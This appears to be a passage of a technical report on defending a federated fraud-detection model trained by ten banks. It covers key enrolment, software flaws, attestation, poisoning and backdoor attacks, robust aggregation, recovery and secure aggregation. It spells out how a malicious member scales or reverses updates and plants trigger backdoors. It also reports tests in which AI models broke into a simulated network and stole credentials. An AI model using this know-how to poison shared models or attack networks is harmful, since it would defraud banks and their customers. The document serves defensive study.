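Some of GovTech's advice is specific enough to test. One of its checks before launch is to connect to the coordinator with a known certificate, an unknown one and a revoked one, and to keep the result as evidence that only the known one was accepted. Banks could write that check into a contract as it stands. But on many other points GovTech tells teams to define something without setting a value. For example, one consortium could issue certificates that last a month and another could issue certificates that last ten years, and both could be following the guide.

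### How two software packages enrol a bank

NVIDIA's FLARE, the software behind the payment experiment by Roth and colleagues, uses certificates much as GovTech recommends. According to NVIDIA, a project administrator creates the root authority and gives each participant a "startup kit" containing the root certificate, the participant's own certificate and its private key. Certificates last 360 days, and mutual TLS is on by default. After logging in, each participant also receives a token signed by the server and attaches it to every message, so the server can recognise the sender even where a company's network rules prevent mutual TLS.

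In this arrangement the administrator generates every bank's private key and may send the kits by email or file transfer. The administrator, or a thief who copied the kits, could therefore pose as any of the ten banks. This may be acceptable for a hospital study with one trusted organiser, but it is poor for banks, because bank A could plausibly deny sending a bad update when someone else has had its key.

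NVIDIA's *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* introduces an alternative called distributed provisioning. Each participant creates its own private key and sends the administrator only a certificate request, which the administrator approves and signs. This makes each bank's key safer and is the right choice for the consortium, but the older method remains available, so a standard would have to require the new one. The administrator also still controls the root authority and could issue a second certificate in bank A's name, so whoever issues certificates would still need to be watched.

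By contrast, Flower, the package GovTech built on, checks a signed timestamp on every request in its default mode, according to Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes*. This prevents one participant from impersonating another or replaying an old message, but it does not restrict who can connect. Anyone with a new key can join, and the check then confirms only that later requests come from the holder of that key.

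To keep strangers out, the operator has to start the server with an extra option and register each participant's public key. This mode works only over encrypted connections. The server proves its identity with a TLS certificate, and the participant proves its own by signing a timestamp with its registered key. This identifies both sides, although it isn't mutual TLS in the strict sense. GovTech accepts an "equivalent strong identity mechanism" in place of a client certificate, and a standard should probably do the same and specify what the check must achieve.

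A participant removed from Flower's list can return only with a new key pair, which is a simple way to handle a departure or a stolen key. However, Flower's instructions mention no expiry date for registered keys, so the consortium would need its own schedule for replacing them.

Both packages support authentication, so a bank should ask which mode is running and who generated the keys. The same questions apply to OpenFL, another open-source package, whose setup scripts create a certificate authority that no outside authority has signed. OpenFL's *Digital Certificates and PKI Requirements* says "Use at your own risk" and warns that trust then depends on how well the project guards that authority's private key.

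### Flaws in the software that does the checking

Even a correct certificate check offers little protection if a programming error lets an attacker bypass it. On April 28, 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three vulnerabilities in FLARE. The most serious, which NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026) rates 9.8 out of 10, let attackers without an account bypass authorisation in the dashboard. An administrator can use the dashboard to invite participants, who then download their startup kits from it, so the flaw was in the enrolment process.

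NVIDIA's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) describes unsafe deserialisation, an error in how software turns an incoming message back into data. The flaw has a severity of 8.8 and could let an attacker run code. The third flaw is path traversal, a failure to restrict which files a request can reach, and stack.watch's *NVIDIA Flare SDK Improper Input Validation Path Traversal (CVE-2026-24204)* (2026) says it could expose information. Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026) gives version 2.7.2 or later as the fix for all three. The day after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation of the first two.

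FLARE had deserialisation flaws before the one found in 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2022-31604* (2022) records one in the certificate module before version 2.1.2, and OSV's *PYSEC-2022-257* (2022) records another in versions before 2.1.4. Both came from Pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens a message. FLARE now exchanges messages in its own format, FOBS, which NVIDIA presents as the secure replacement, but the 2026 flaw was in FOBS.

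An attacker needed only low-level access to exploit that flaw. An intruder with one consortium member's credentials might well have had that access, so strict control over who joins would not have been enough.

The security company Meterian lists no known flaws in Flower 1.29.0 in its vulnerability database. This is weak evidence that Flower is safer, since few people may have looked for flaws in it.

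GovTech recommends scanning software packages for known vulnerabilities, keeping a list of their components and fixing the version of each one so that results are repeatable. But a bank that never changes its fixed versions will keep using them even after a vulnerability is found. A technical baseline would need a deadline for critical updates that applies to all ten banks and the coordinator.

### How likely is a thief to have a valid key?

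An intruder with genuine credentials can get past all these checks, as thieves did when they sent payment orders from Bangladesh Bank in 2016. It is hard to estimate how often this would happen to a federated system, and the best recent evidence is indirect.

In *A Mythos moment?*, a July 2026 bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues assess how AI changes the risk of cyberattacks on the financial system. They note that there is a black market in stolen credentials, and they argue that AI may favour attackers because an attacker needs only one way in, while a defender has to protect every system all the time. They give no probability that an intruder will obtain a bank's credentials.

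They also report tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which AI models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Stealing credentials from a browser was one of the earlier milestones. Two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, took over the whole network in some of their ten attempts. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack costs roughly $5,000–10,000 with Mythos Preview, about a fifth of that with other leading models, and as little as $50–100 with the cheapest ones. The models tested date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have followed.

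These are prices per attempt, and the cheap models may fail far more often. Stealing a password from an employee's browser in a simulated company also differs from stealing the private key on a bank's training machine, which few people should be able to reach. The evidence suggests that attempts will become cheaper and more frequent, but it doesn't show how many will succeed.

The risk grows with the size of the consortium. If each of the ten banks independently had a 2% chance of losing control of its key in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. At 5% per bank, it would be about 40%. The 2% and 5% figures are invented, but they illustrate why even a bank with excellent security should care about the weakest member. Real banks also share software and suppliers, so several could lose their keys at once.

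It therefore seems reasonable to plan as if a key will probably be stolen during the life of the system. A bank can keep its private key in a hardware module that signs messages but doesn't release the key. A thief then can't copy the key and use it elsewhere, so the consortium has better grounds for believing that the sending machine belongs to bank A. But an intruder who controls the training machine can still use the module to sign messages.

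### Evidence about the code

A certificate doesn't show what software a machine is running. GovTech wants each organisation to verify the signature on its software before installing it, which protects an honest bank from a tampered package. The coordinator still has to trust that the bank checked the signature and hasn't changed the software since.

Remote attestation can replace some of that trust. It depends on a trusted execution environment, the kind of protected area in a processor that Swift planned for its server. When the agreed software starts there, the processor computes a hash of it, a short value that changes if anyone alters the code. The processor signs the hash with a key that the chip maker has certified. The other party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects. It should also send a fresh random number for the processor to include in what it signs,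 so that nobody can reuse an old signature. If everything matches, the other party releases what the software needs to continue, such as a decryption key.

The banks could use attestation to check the coordinator before sending it anything. If the coordinator's server runs the agreed averaging code in a protected area, neither the operating company nor the cloud provider should be able to see individual updates or alter the model. The coordinator could also check that bank A runs the agreed training code and adds the agreed amount of noise. NVIDIA describes both uses for FLARE. NVIDIA's roadmap lists protected virtual machines on AMD processors with NVIDIA graphics chips as already supported, and gives the last quarter of 2026 as the target for supporting Intel's equivalent.

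GovTech's Singapore guide includes attestation only in an optional extension for encrypted queries to a finished model, where it protects the keys. A consortium could follow the guide's whole training procedure and still have no independent evidence of what software each bank is running.

In attestation, a matching hash identifies the code but doesn't show that it is safe, so a machine running a vulnerable version of FLARE would have passed if the banks had approved that version. Every upgrade changes the hash, and all ten banks have to agree on the new one. A valid signature from a genuine chip also doesn't show who owns the machine. To prove ownership, the bank has to register its particular processors with the consortium or create its certificate key inside the protected area, which ties the certificate to the attestation.

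The hardware's protection can fail. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device, built from parts that cost less than $1,000, between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address the same way each time, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including keys that Intel machines use for attestation. An attacker with those attestation keys can sign valid evidence for software that isn't in a protected area. The researchers also extracted keys from virtual machines protected by AMD's technology.

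The attack requires physical access, and Intel and AMD don't promise protection against attacks of this kind. How much this matters depends on whom the consortium is worried about. A remote hacker cannot attach a device to bank A's server, but a cloud provider's technician could, and so could bank A itself. Attestation therefore gives much better assurance against an intruder at an honest bank than against a dishonest bank. Accepting only registered processors would at least prevent someone from buying a server, extracting its key and using it to pose as a member.

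### Honest code and dishonest data

Even if bank A's key is safe, its machine is registered and the hardware works perfectly, the protected software still trains on whatever records the bank gives it. A small bank with 4 million payments could supply each one 25 times, and the software would correctly count 100 million records. The banks could add a check for duplicates, but the software has no way to recognise an invented payment.

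This can happen even if the bank is honest. An employee could change fraud labels in a database before the training software reads them. The resulting update would carry a valid signature from approved code on bank A's machine, but could still teach the shared model to let certain frauds through.

A payment network could confirm that a payment took place, and the protected software could reject records without that confirmation. But the label marking the payment as fraudulent or legitimate usually comes from the bank's own investigation, and the other nine banks have no independent record of what it found.

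## Poisoned updates from a member bank, and defences against them

The other nine banks can't check bank A's fraud labels, so they have to judge its contribution by the update alone. An update is a long list of numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether the records behind it were genuine. The coordinator can limit how far any one update moves the model and compare the banks' updates with each other. Both measures help, but some of the best-known defences would also discard what an unusual bank has learned.

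### False labels, manipulated updates and backdoors

The simplest attack is to change the labels. An employee with access to bank A's database could mark payments through a gang's pass-through accounts as legitimate. The bank's update would then train the shared model to treat forwarding money within minutes as normal for a new account.

Fraudsters who are only customers can't change labels, but their own harmless payments can mislead the model even when correctly labelled. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "clean-label poisoning" for attacks that leave the labels unchanged. It describes them as hard to notice, but infeasible when participants' data differ, as banks' data do.

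Someone who controls the training machine can ignore the data and write the update directly. If honest training would raise a parameter by 0.02, an intruder can send −0.02, or −2. An extortionist could reverse bank A's whole update this way and make the shared model worse at catching every kind of fraud. Cao, Fang and colleagues point out in *FLTrust* (2020) that writing the update directly gives an attacker at least as much power as supplying false data, because the attacker can always train on false data and send the result.

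A backdoor can come from false data or from a manipulated update. A model with a backdoor works normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen. Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores money laundering linked to a certain account number. The trigger could also be a combination of ordinary facts, such as an amount ending in 37 cents and a time between 3:00 and 3:10 a.m. To plant the backdoor, the attacker copies some fraudulent payments, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them legitimate and trains on the enlarged dataset.

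A backdoor is probably more useful to a gang than general sabotage. The banks' accuracy tests contain almost no payments with the trigger, so the results look normal while the gang's payments go through. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, lists backdoors of this kind in fraud screening and credit approval.

### What one bank can do to an average

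Suppose the ten banks have equal weight, so the coordinator adds up their changes and divides by ten. For one parameter, nine honest banks send 0.00, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, which add up to 0.18. The tenth bank wants the parameter to fall by 0.05. It multiplies its target by ten, which cancels the averaging, and subtracts what the others sent:

$$10 \times (-0.05) - 0.18 = -0.68, \qquad \frac{0.18 - 0.68}{10} = -0.05 .$$

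*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if updates are combined by any weighted average, a single participant can set every parameter of the shared model at once. To hit the target exactly, the attacker has to know the other updates. But late in training those are usually small, so multiplying the intended change by ten gets close.

An obvious remedy is to limit the size of an update. Its length, $\lVert\Delta\rVert$, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The coordinator sets a maximum length $c$ and shrinks any longer update to fit, which researchers call clipping or norm-bounding:

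$$\Delta \;\to\; \Delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}\right).$$

After clipping, one bank can pull the average by at most $c/10$ in a round, however large the update it sent.

Clipping slows an attacker by shrinking large updates, but it doesn't change their direction. A bank that pushes the model in the same direction for 20 rounds can contribute up to $2c$ in total. If this makes the model worse on ordinary payments, the other banks' training counteracts it. Their training does little to counteract a backdoor, because they have hardly any payments with the trigger.

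The limit of $c/10$ also assumes equal weights, and a bank can gain weight by overstating its record count. If nine banks have 1 million records each and the tenth claims 9 million, the apparent total is 18 million and the tenth bank has half the weight. The limit on its influence then rises from $c/10$ to $c/2$.

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) recommend capping the amount of data each participant may contribute, which they found highly effective against false data in networks of phones. A group of ten banks could do better by using audited payment volumes to set the weight given to each bank's update, and writing those weights into the contract. This would be cheap and would remove the incentive for banks to overstate how much data they have.

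### Replacing the average

The coordinator can also use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule whose result extreme values cannot move far. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) analyses two such rules, both of which treat each parameter separately. "Byzantine" is the technical term for participants who may send anything.

To compute the coordinate-wise median, the coordinator sorts the banks' values and takes the middle one. With ten banks, it averages the fifth and sixth values. In the example above, the sorted values run from −0.68 to 0.04 and the median is 0.02, the same as the average of the honest banks.

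To compute the trimmed mean, the coordinator removes the $k$ largest and $k$ smallest values and averages the rest. With $k = 1$, it removes −0.68 and 0.04 and gets 0.0175. The value of $k$ must be at least the number of attackers the consortium wants to withstand and less than half the number of banks, so ten banks can set it no higher than 4.

A minority of attackers can still give the median the wrong sign if the honest banks disagree. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example with five participants. Three honest participants send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the parameter falls when it should rise.

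Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates:

1. The consortium decides how many malicious banks, $f$, it wants to withstand among its $n$ members.
2. For each update, the coordinator calculates the squared distance to every other update.
3. It adds up the $n - f - 2$ smallest of these distances, and the sum is the update's score.
4. It applies the update with the lowest score to the model and discards all the others.

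With ten banks and $f = 3$, each score covers the five nearest updates. If the score counted all the distances, two attackers could cooperate. One would send a very remote update to shift the centre of the whole group, and the other would place its update at the new centre and be selected. Leaving out the largest distances prevents this.

The mathematical guarantee requires $n > 2f + 2$, where $n is the number of member banks and $f$ is the number of attackers. It therefore doesn't cover a group of four banks, even against one attacker. Five banks can withstand one attacker, and ten can withstand three.

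Krum also wastes most of the banks' training, because it uses only one bank's update in each round. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the rules on a photograph recognition task with 1,000 participants whose data differed. Plain averaging and the trimmed mean both reached 86.6% accuracy, Multi-Krum (which averages several selected updates) reached 86.2%, and the median reached 84.2%. Krum reached 46.9%.

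The standard versions of all these rules count each bank once, so a bank gains nothing by misreporting how many records it holds. But the five small banks in the consortium then get half the total weight with a fifth of the records, while the two large banks get a fifth of the weight with half the records.

FLTrust takes a different approach. The coordinator has a small clean dataset of its own, called the root dataset, and trains on it each round to produce a reference update, $\Delta_0$. It gives each bank's update a trust score $s_i$ based on the angle $\theta_i$ between that update and the reference. It then rescales every update to the length of the reference and averages them according to their scores:

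$$s_i = \max(0, \cos\theta_i), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\lVert\Delta_0\rVert}{\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

An update in the same direction as the reference scores 1, one at 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0. The method doesn't need an honest majority. When Cao and colleagues had 60% of the participants collude against it in a test on handwritten digits, the model's error rate was 4%, the same as with plain averaging and no attack. The root datasets in their main tests had fewer than 100 examples.

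The root dataset is the difficult part for banks. If 0.5% of payments are fraudulent, a random sample of 100 contains an average of 0.5 fraudulent payments, so the banks would have to collect fraud cases deliberately and agree on who supplies them. They would also have to give the coordinator payment records, which federated learning was supposed to avoid. The method works well only if the root data resemble the participants' data overall. If a bank discovers a type of fraud missing from the root dataset, its update may get a low score even though the other banks need it.

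### When an honest bank looks like an attacker

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum can also discard what only one bank has learned, because they limit the influence of updates that differ from the other banks'. Suppose one of ten banks serves many migrant workers who send money home, and it has learned to recognise a fraud that targets them. For a parameter that helps detect this fraud, it sends 0.30 while the other nine send 0.00. The average is 0.03, so the shared model learns a little about the fraud, but the median and the trimmed mean are both zero, so with either of them it learns nothing.

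In the payment experiment by Roth and colleagues, training together helped largely because it combined what each bank knew about different frauds. A robust rule might have removed much of that benefit, although they didn't test this.

The mathematics points the same way. Blanchard and colleagues assume that all honest participants draw their data from the same source. Their guarantee also needs the honest updates to agree closely:

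$$\eta(n,f)\,\sqrt{d}\,\sigma < \lVert g \rVert .$$

Here $g$ is the true direction of improvement, $\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$ is the typical distance of an honest update from it, and $\eta$ depends on the number of banks and attackers. For ten banks, $\eta$ is about 4.8 with one attacker and 9.1 with three. A typical honest update may therefore differ from $g$ by at most about 21% of the length of $g$ with one attacker, and 11% with three. Updates from banks with different customers would probably differ by more than this, especially late in training, when $g$ becomes small.

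More data would not necessarily help. If $m$ banks hold $n$ records each and a share $\alpha$ of them is malicious, *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* puts the trimmed mean's error at roughly

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}} .$$

The first part, the damage from the attackers, shrinks as $n$ grows, because honest participants who sample the same population send increasingly similar updates, which makes an attacker's update harder to disguise. But updates from banks with different customers continue to differ, however many records the banks have.

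Poisoned updates can also look normal. *Secure and Private Federated Learning* (2025) tested several versions of Krum on short texts labelled positive or negative, with attackers who swapped the labels. All the versions performed poorly because the false labels moved the updates in a wrong but believable direction. The poisoned updates were close enough to the others for Krum to select them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, concludes that differences between participants' data make poisoning easier and robust aggregation weaker.

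Because the consortium has only ten members, its coordinator can call a bank that sends an outlying update and ask what changed, which a phone maker can't do. The bank might have acquired a competitor, encountered a new kind of fraud or had an intruder. Calling takes time and works only if the coordinator can see individual updates, but it seems better to use the rules to prompt a call than to discard outliers automatically.

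### A test with five attackers among twenty

Nayak (2024), in *Differentially Private Federated Learning with Byzantine-Robust Aggregation*, tested the trimmed mean for use in banking and healthcare, but only on artificial data. Nayak generated 12,000 records with 24 features each. About 30% of the records were in the rarer class, which represented fraud or illness. Nayak divided 9,600 records unevenly among 20 simulated institutions for training and used the other 2,400 for testing.

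Five of the 20 institutions were attackers. Each trained honestly, then reversed its update and doubled it. The coordinator used a trimmed mean, which dropped the highest 30% and the lowest 30% of values for each parameter and averaged the remaining eight. In some runs, the institutions also clipped their updates and added noise for differential privacy. Training lasted 60 rounds, and the results are averages over the last five rounds.

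| Setting | Accuracy | F1 score on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain averaging | 84.1% | 0.722 |
| Attack, plain averaging | 67.7% | 0.030 |
| Attack, averaging with noise | 66.3% | 0.024 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 76.7% | 0.393 |
| Attack, trimmed mean with noise | 65.1% | 0.119 |

The accuracy figures understate the damage from the attack. A model that always chose the common class would be right about 70% of the time, which is more accurate than the model trained with plain averaging was under attack. The F1 score shows that the attacked model had almost stopped detecting the rarer class. The trimmed mean recovered about half of the original F1 score, but adding noise then removed most of that gain.

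The trimmed mean relies on sorting, and noise interferes with this by spreading out the honest values, which makes the attackers' values harder to separate from them. Nayak found that the trimmed mean's advantage over averaging narrowed as the noise increased. A consortium therefore can't choose its privacy setting and its defence against poisoning separately.

Nayak also varied the share of attackers. Plain averaging performed well when attackers made up less than about 20% of participants, but at 35% its accuracy was only 32%. Arithmetic helps explain the drop. If all honest updates are equal and 25% of participants send them reversed and doubled, the average is 0.75 − 0.50, or a quarter of the honest update. Training is slower but still goes in the right direction. If more than a third of participants do this, the average reverses. The trimmed mean declined more gradually and failed near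 30%, the share of values it removed from each end.

The experiment is useful evidence that the trimmed mean can help and that noise weakens it, but it is a poor guide to how well a real consortium would do. Its fraud rate of 30% is far higher than in real payments, each institution had only 480 training records on average, and the attackers made no attempt to hide.

The privacy calculation is also doubtful. Nayak's approximate formula gives an epsilon of about 9 for the main experiment, assuming that each institution takes part in one round in 20. In the published algorithm, all 20 institutions take part in every round. With full participation, the same formula gives about 186, so the noise may have reduced accuracy while guaranteeing very little privacy.

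### Attacks that get past the rules

A careful attacker would keep the poisoned update close to the honest ones. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents such an attack, for malicious software that has infected several participants but whose copies can't communicate with each other. Each infected participant calculates its honest update, then adds a push in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the push on how far the shared model has moved between earlier rounds, which gives an estimate of how much honest updates typically differ. The attack doesn't require information about which defence the coordinator uses.

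With 20% of participants infected, the attack lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 95% to about 14% under plain averaging. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points with the median, 15 with the trimmed mean and about 12 with Multi-Krum. It fell by 79 to 81 points with four newer defences, which were hardly better than plain averaging. FLTrust did best, with a fall of 7 points. On the harder task of recognising photographs, with 50 participants, accuracy fell by 51 points with the trimmed mean.

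Twenty percent would be two banks out of ten, well within the number that the trimmed mean and Krum are supposed to withstand. An 80-point loss would be obvious, but a loss of a few points might go unnoticed because, as Shejwalkar and colleagues observe, an operator has no reliable benchmark for the accuracy the model would have reached without the attack.

Defences are improving too. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) tests a method that tries to identify attackers when 10% to 40% of participants are malicious. On artificial data, the method found nearly all the attackers under four of the six attacks, including swapped labels, and at least 80% on average under a harder one. The median and Krum kept accuracy at around 87–90% on the same data but got worse as the share of attackers grew. The six attacks did not include XFED, so the results don't show whether the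 method would stop it.

### Does the argument from phones apply to banks?

Shejwalkar and colleagues think research on poisoning has exaggerated the danger. Many studies assume that the attacker controls a quarter of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones, which would cost more than $6 billion at their estimate of $25 each. They consider 0.1% of participants a realistic upper limit for attackers who supply false data, and 0.01% for those who break into the phones and manipulate updates.

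At these levels, even plain averaging works fairly well. On the photograph task, false data lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulated updates lowered it to 82.9%. Phones have extra protection because the coordinator picks only a small fraction of them for each round, and most rounds include no attacker. With a robust rule or clipping alone, the loss was under one percentage point in most tests, even with 1% of phones compromised.

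This arithmetic does not apply to the consortium. One compromised bank is 10% of the membership, a thousand times the 0.01% limit, and it takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that false data could defeat clipping when 10% of participants were compromised. They considered that share impractically high, but it is the smallest an attacker can have among ten banks.

One study argues that manipulated updates aren't a practical threat when the participants are organisations such as banks and hospitals, because these have contracts and professionally maintained software, and an attacker would have to stay inside one for a long time. For this setting, the study tested only false data from customers, with 50 organisations, and found no effect even with plain averaging.

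The result for customers is reassuring, and it probably holds for ten banks too, since a few dishonest customers have little effect among millions of records. The claim about break-ins is weaker, because a contract deters a bank's management from cheating but not intruders like the thieves who robbed Bangladesh Bank. The estimates by Aldasoro and colleagues also suggest that break-ins are becoming cheaper to attempt.

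The study's experiments also measure only general loss of accuracy, not the targeted misclassification that would interest a gang most. The study acknowledges in its appendix that simple label changes can plant a backdoor in a system with state-of-the-art defences. It cites earlier work in which a single attacker made an averaged model misclassify a chosen example every time.

Mouri and colleagues argue that organisations are unlikely to collude, because it is difficult to break into several secure networks and coordinate them. That seems right for deliberate conspiracies. But several banks may run the same training software, and a flaw in it could expose them all at once. If four of the ten were compromised, Krum's guarantee would no longer apply.

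Some designers of systems for banks already plan for a malicious member. *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) assumes that a bank may send random noise, corrupted numbers or a backdoor. This is a more sensible starting point for a standard than Roth and colleagues' assumption that participants are honest.

None of these studies reports a real case in which someone poisoned a model that banks had trained together, and the survey by Zeng and colleagues draws its examples from research papers. The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the risk is low, because few banks have trained models together and the best-documented trials used artificial payments. A successful backdoor might also go unnoticed, and a bank that found one might not announce it.

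### Recovering after an attack

If the consortium discovers that an intruder has been manipulating bank A's updates, removing bank A prevents further damage to the model but does not undo the effects of its earlier updates.

The quickest response is to restore an earlier version of the model, but Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) note in *FedRecover* that the coordinator doesn't know in which round the attack began. Detection methods usually need several rounds of updates to identify an attacker reliably, and by then the attacker has often already poisoned the model. If investigators know the trigger, they can run each stored model on payments that contain it and find the first version that let those payments through. Otherwise they have to restore a version old enough to be safe, and they lose everything the honest banks have contributed since.

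Retraining from the beginning without bank A is slower but more certain. It is more practical for ten banks with powerful computers than for the phones researchers often have in mind when they call it too demanding. The federated model that Roth and colleagues trained needed only 20 rounds to reach its main result. Bank A could rejoin the training once it had removed the intruder and checked its data.

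Faster methods need more records. In FedRecover, the coordinator keeps every version of the model and every participant's updates. It restarts training without the attackers and uses this history to estimate the remaining participants' updates. It asks them for real updates only at the start, at the end and at intervals in between. In one test with 40 attackers, FedRecover reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1%. Retraining did equally well, but FedRecover saved the participants 88% of the work on average.

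*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the poisoned model instead. Its method, FAUN, averages each attacker's last ten updates and adjusts the average to do as much harm as possible on a small clean dataset. The server subtracts this adjusted average from the model over about ten rounds while the honest participants keep training, and then returns to ordinary training.

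The test of FAUN had 20 participants, six of them attackers. On handwritten digits, FAUN cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.8% to 0.5%, and retraining cut it to 0.3%. FAUN took 124 seconds, retraining 406 and FedRecover 744. FedRecover took longer than retraining probably because it shifts work to the server instead of removing it. On news articles, the backdoor's success rate was 2.7% after FAUN and 0.7% after retraining. If those rates applied to payments, a gang that sent 1,000 payments with the trigger would get 27 through after FAUN and seven after retraining. A consortium with the time and computing power to retrain probably should.

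| Way to recover | What the consortium must have kept |
|---|---|
| Restore an earlier model | Every version of the model, and evidence of when the attack began |
| Retrain without the bank | The agreed settings and software, and the other banks' training data |
| FedRecover | Every version of the model, and every bank's update in every round |
| FAUN | The poisoned model, the attackers' last ten updates and a small clean dataset |

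All these methods work best when the consortium has correctly identified the attackers. FedRecover tolerates some mistakes, but an attacker who remains can interfere with the recovery. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (2025) demonstrates attacks during recovery, and finds that a method based on stored history failed to produce a clean model when the original training had been attacked.

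The minimum log that GovTech recommends for a pilot is enough to restore an earlier version of the model and helps with retraining, but it doesn't include individual updates, which FedRecover and FAUN both need. Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle, since 100 rounds of updates from ten banks would take up about 4 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters. But an attacker may be able to reconstruct customers' payments from those updates, so the archive would need a deletion date and protection as strong as that of the payment records.

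Recovering the model also does not reverse the payments that the poisoned version already approved. The banks would need to keep the inputs to each score so that they could rescore those payments and look for the ones that should have been stopped.

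## Secure aggregation hides poisoned updates as well as private ones

A coordinator that can see each bank's update can check it for signs of poisoning, but may also be able to reconstruct customers' payments from it. Secure aggregation prevents that reconstruction by giving the coordinator only the sum of the updates, which is enough for ordinary averaging. But the coordinator then lacks the individual updates that defences such as Krum, the median and FLTrust need to compare.

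### Adding three numbers without seeing them

Suppose banks A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and −2 for one parameter. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. A and B get 5, A and C get −3, and B and C get 8. In each pair, the bank that comes first in the alphabet adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it:

$$A:\; 4+5-3=6 \qquad B:\; 7-5+8=10 \qquad C:\; -2+3-8=-7$$

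The coordinator receives 6, 10 and −7. Each mask appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the masks cancel and the messages add up to 9, the sum of the true updates.

Masks this small would still reveal something about the updates. In practice, the numbers wrap around at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock. A mask is equally likely to be any number in the range, so each message is too, whatever update it hides.

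Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, developed the standard version for phones. With ten banks, it works like this:

1. Each bank creates a private key and a public key, and the coordinator passes the public keys around. A combines its private key with B's public key, and B does the reverse. Both get the same secret number, which the coordinator cannot calculate.
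2. Each bank splits its private key into ten encrypted shares, one per bank. Any seven shares, for example, can rebuild the key, but six reveal nothing about it.
3. Each pair expands its secret number into one mask for every parameter, and each bank sends its masked update.
4. The coordinator adds up the messages and removes any masks that did not cancel because a bank dropped out.

The banks also need to know that the public keys belong to real members. A coordinator that controlled the certificate authority could invent nine partners for bank A, and would then know all of A's masks.

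For a weighted average, each bank can multiply its update by its record count and send the count as another masked number. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) hides both the weight and the update this way. Masking the count would also hide an overstated one, which strengthens the case for fixing the weights in the contract.

### When a bank drops out

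Suppose C exchanges keys but loses its connection before sending its message. The coordinator has 6 + 10 = 16, although the updates from A and B add up to 11. The extra 5 comes from the masks they share with C, −3 and 8. The coordinator collects enough shares to rebuild C's private key, recalculates these masks and subtracts them.

But C may only have been slow. If its −7 arrives after the coordinator has rebuilt C's key, the coordinator can remove the masks and read C's update, −2. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each bank add a second mask, which it chooses alone and also splits into shares. If C's second mask is 20, it sends 13 instead of −7. For each bank, the others release shares of either its key or its second mask, never both. The coordinator can then remove the pairwise masks from C's late message but not the second mask, so it gets 18 and can't recover the −2.

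A dishonest coordinator could try to get both by telling some banks that C had dropped out and others that it hadn't. To prevent this, the banks sign the list of participants and check each other's signatures before releasing any shares. With a threshold of seven, the coordinator would need 14 shares in total. Each honest bank provides only one, so at least four of the ten would have to help it cheat. The same threshold lets a round finish with up to three banks missing.

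*LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies rebuilding the masks as a major bottleneck for large groups, but ten banks form only 45 pairs. The software is also available in Flower, whose *Secure Aggregation Protocols* lists the 2017 protocol and a successor, SecAgg+, among the package's features.

### One poisoned update and three suspects

Now suppose B sends a poisoned update of −40 instead of 7. With the same masks, its message is −37, and the coordinator receives 6, −37 and −7, which add up to −38. The −37 looks suspicious, but A could equally have sent the −40. If B's update was 4 and the masks were 46 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and 5 for B and C, the messages would be identical:

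$$A:\; -40+46+0=6 \qquad B:\; 4-46+5=-37 \qquad C:\; -2-0-5=-7$$

When every mask is equally likely, the messages give the coordinator no reason to suspect B more than A. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) notes that secure aggregation makes its attack easier, because the server can't detect an unusual update or trace it to a participant.

A coordinator expecting a total near 9 would at least notice −38, but a patient attacker could plant a backdoor without causing such a jump. Even when the coordinator does notice, the log records only that A, B and C took part.

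The coordinator could look for the attacker by repeating the sum with one bank left out each time, but it would then learn the update of every bank it tested. Leaving out B changes the total from −38 to 2, so B's update must be −40. Leaving out A changes the total to −42, so A's honest update must be 4.

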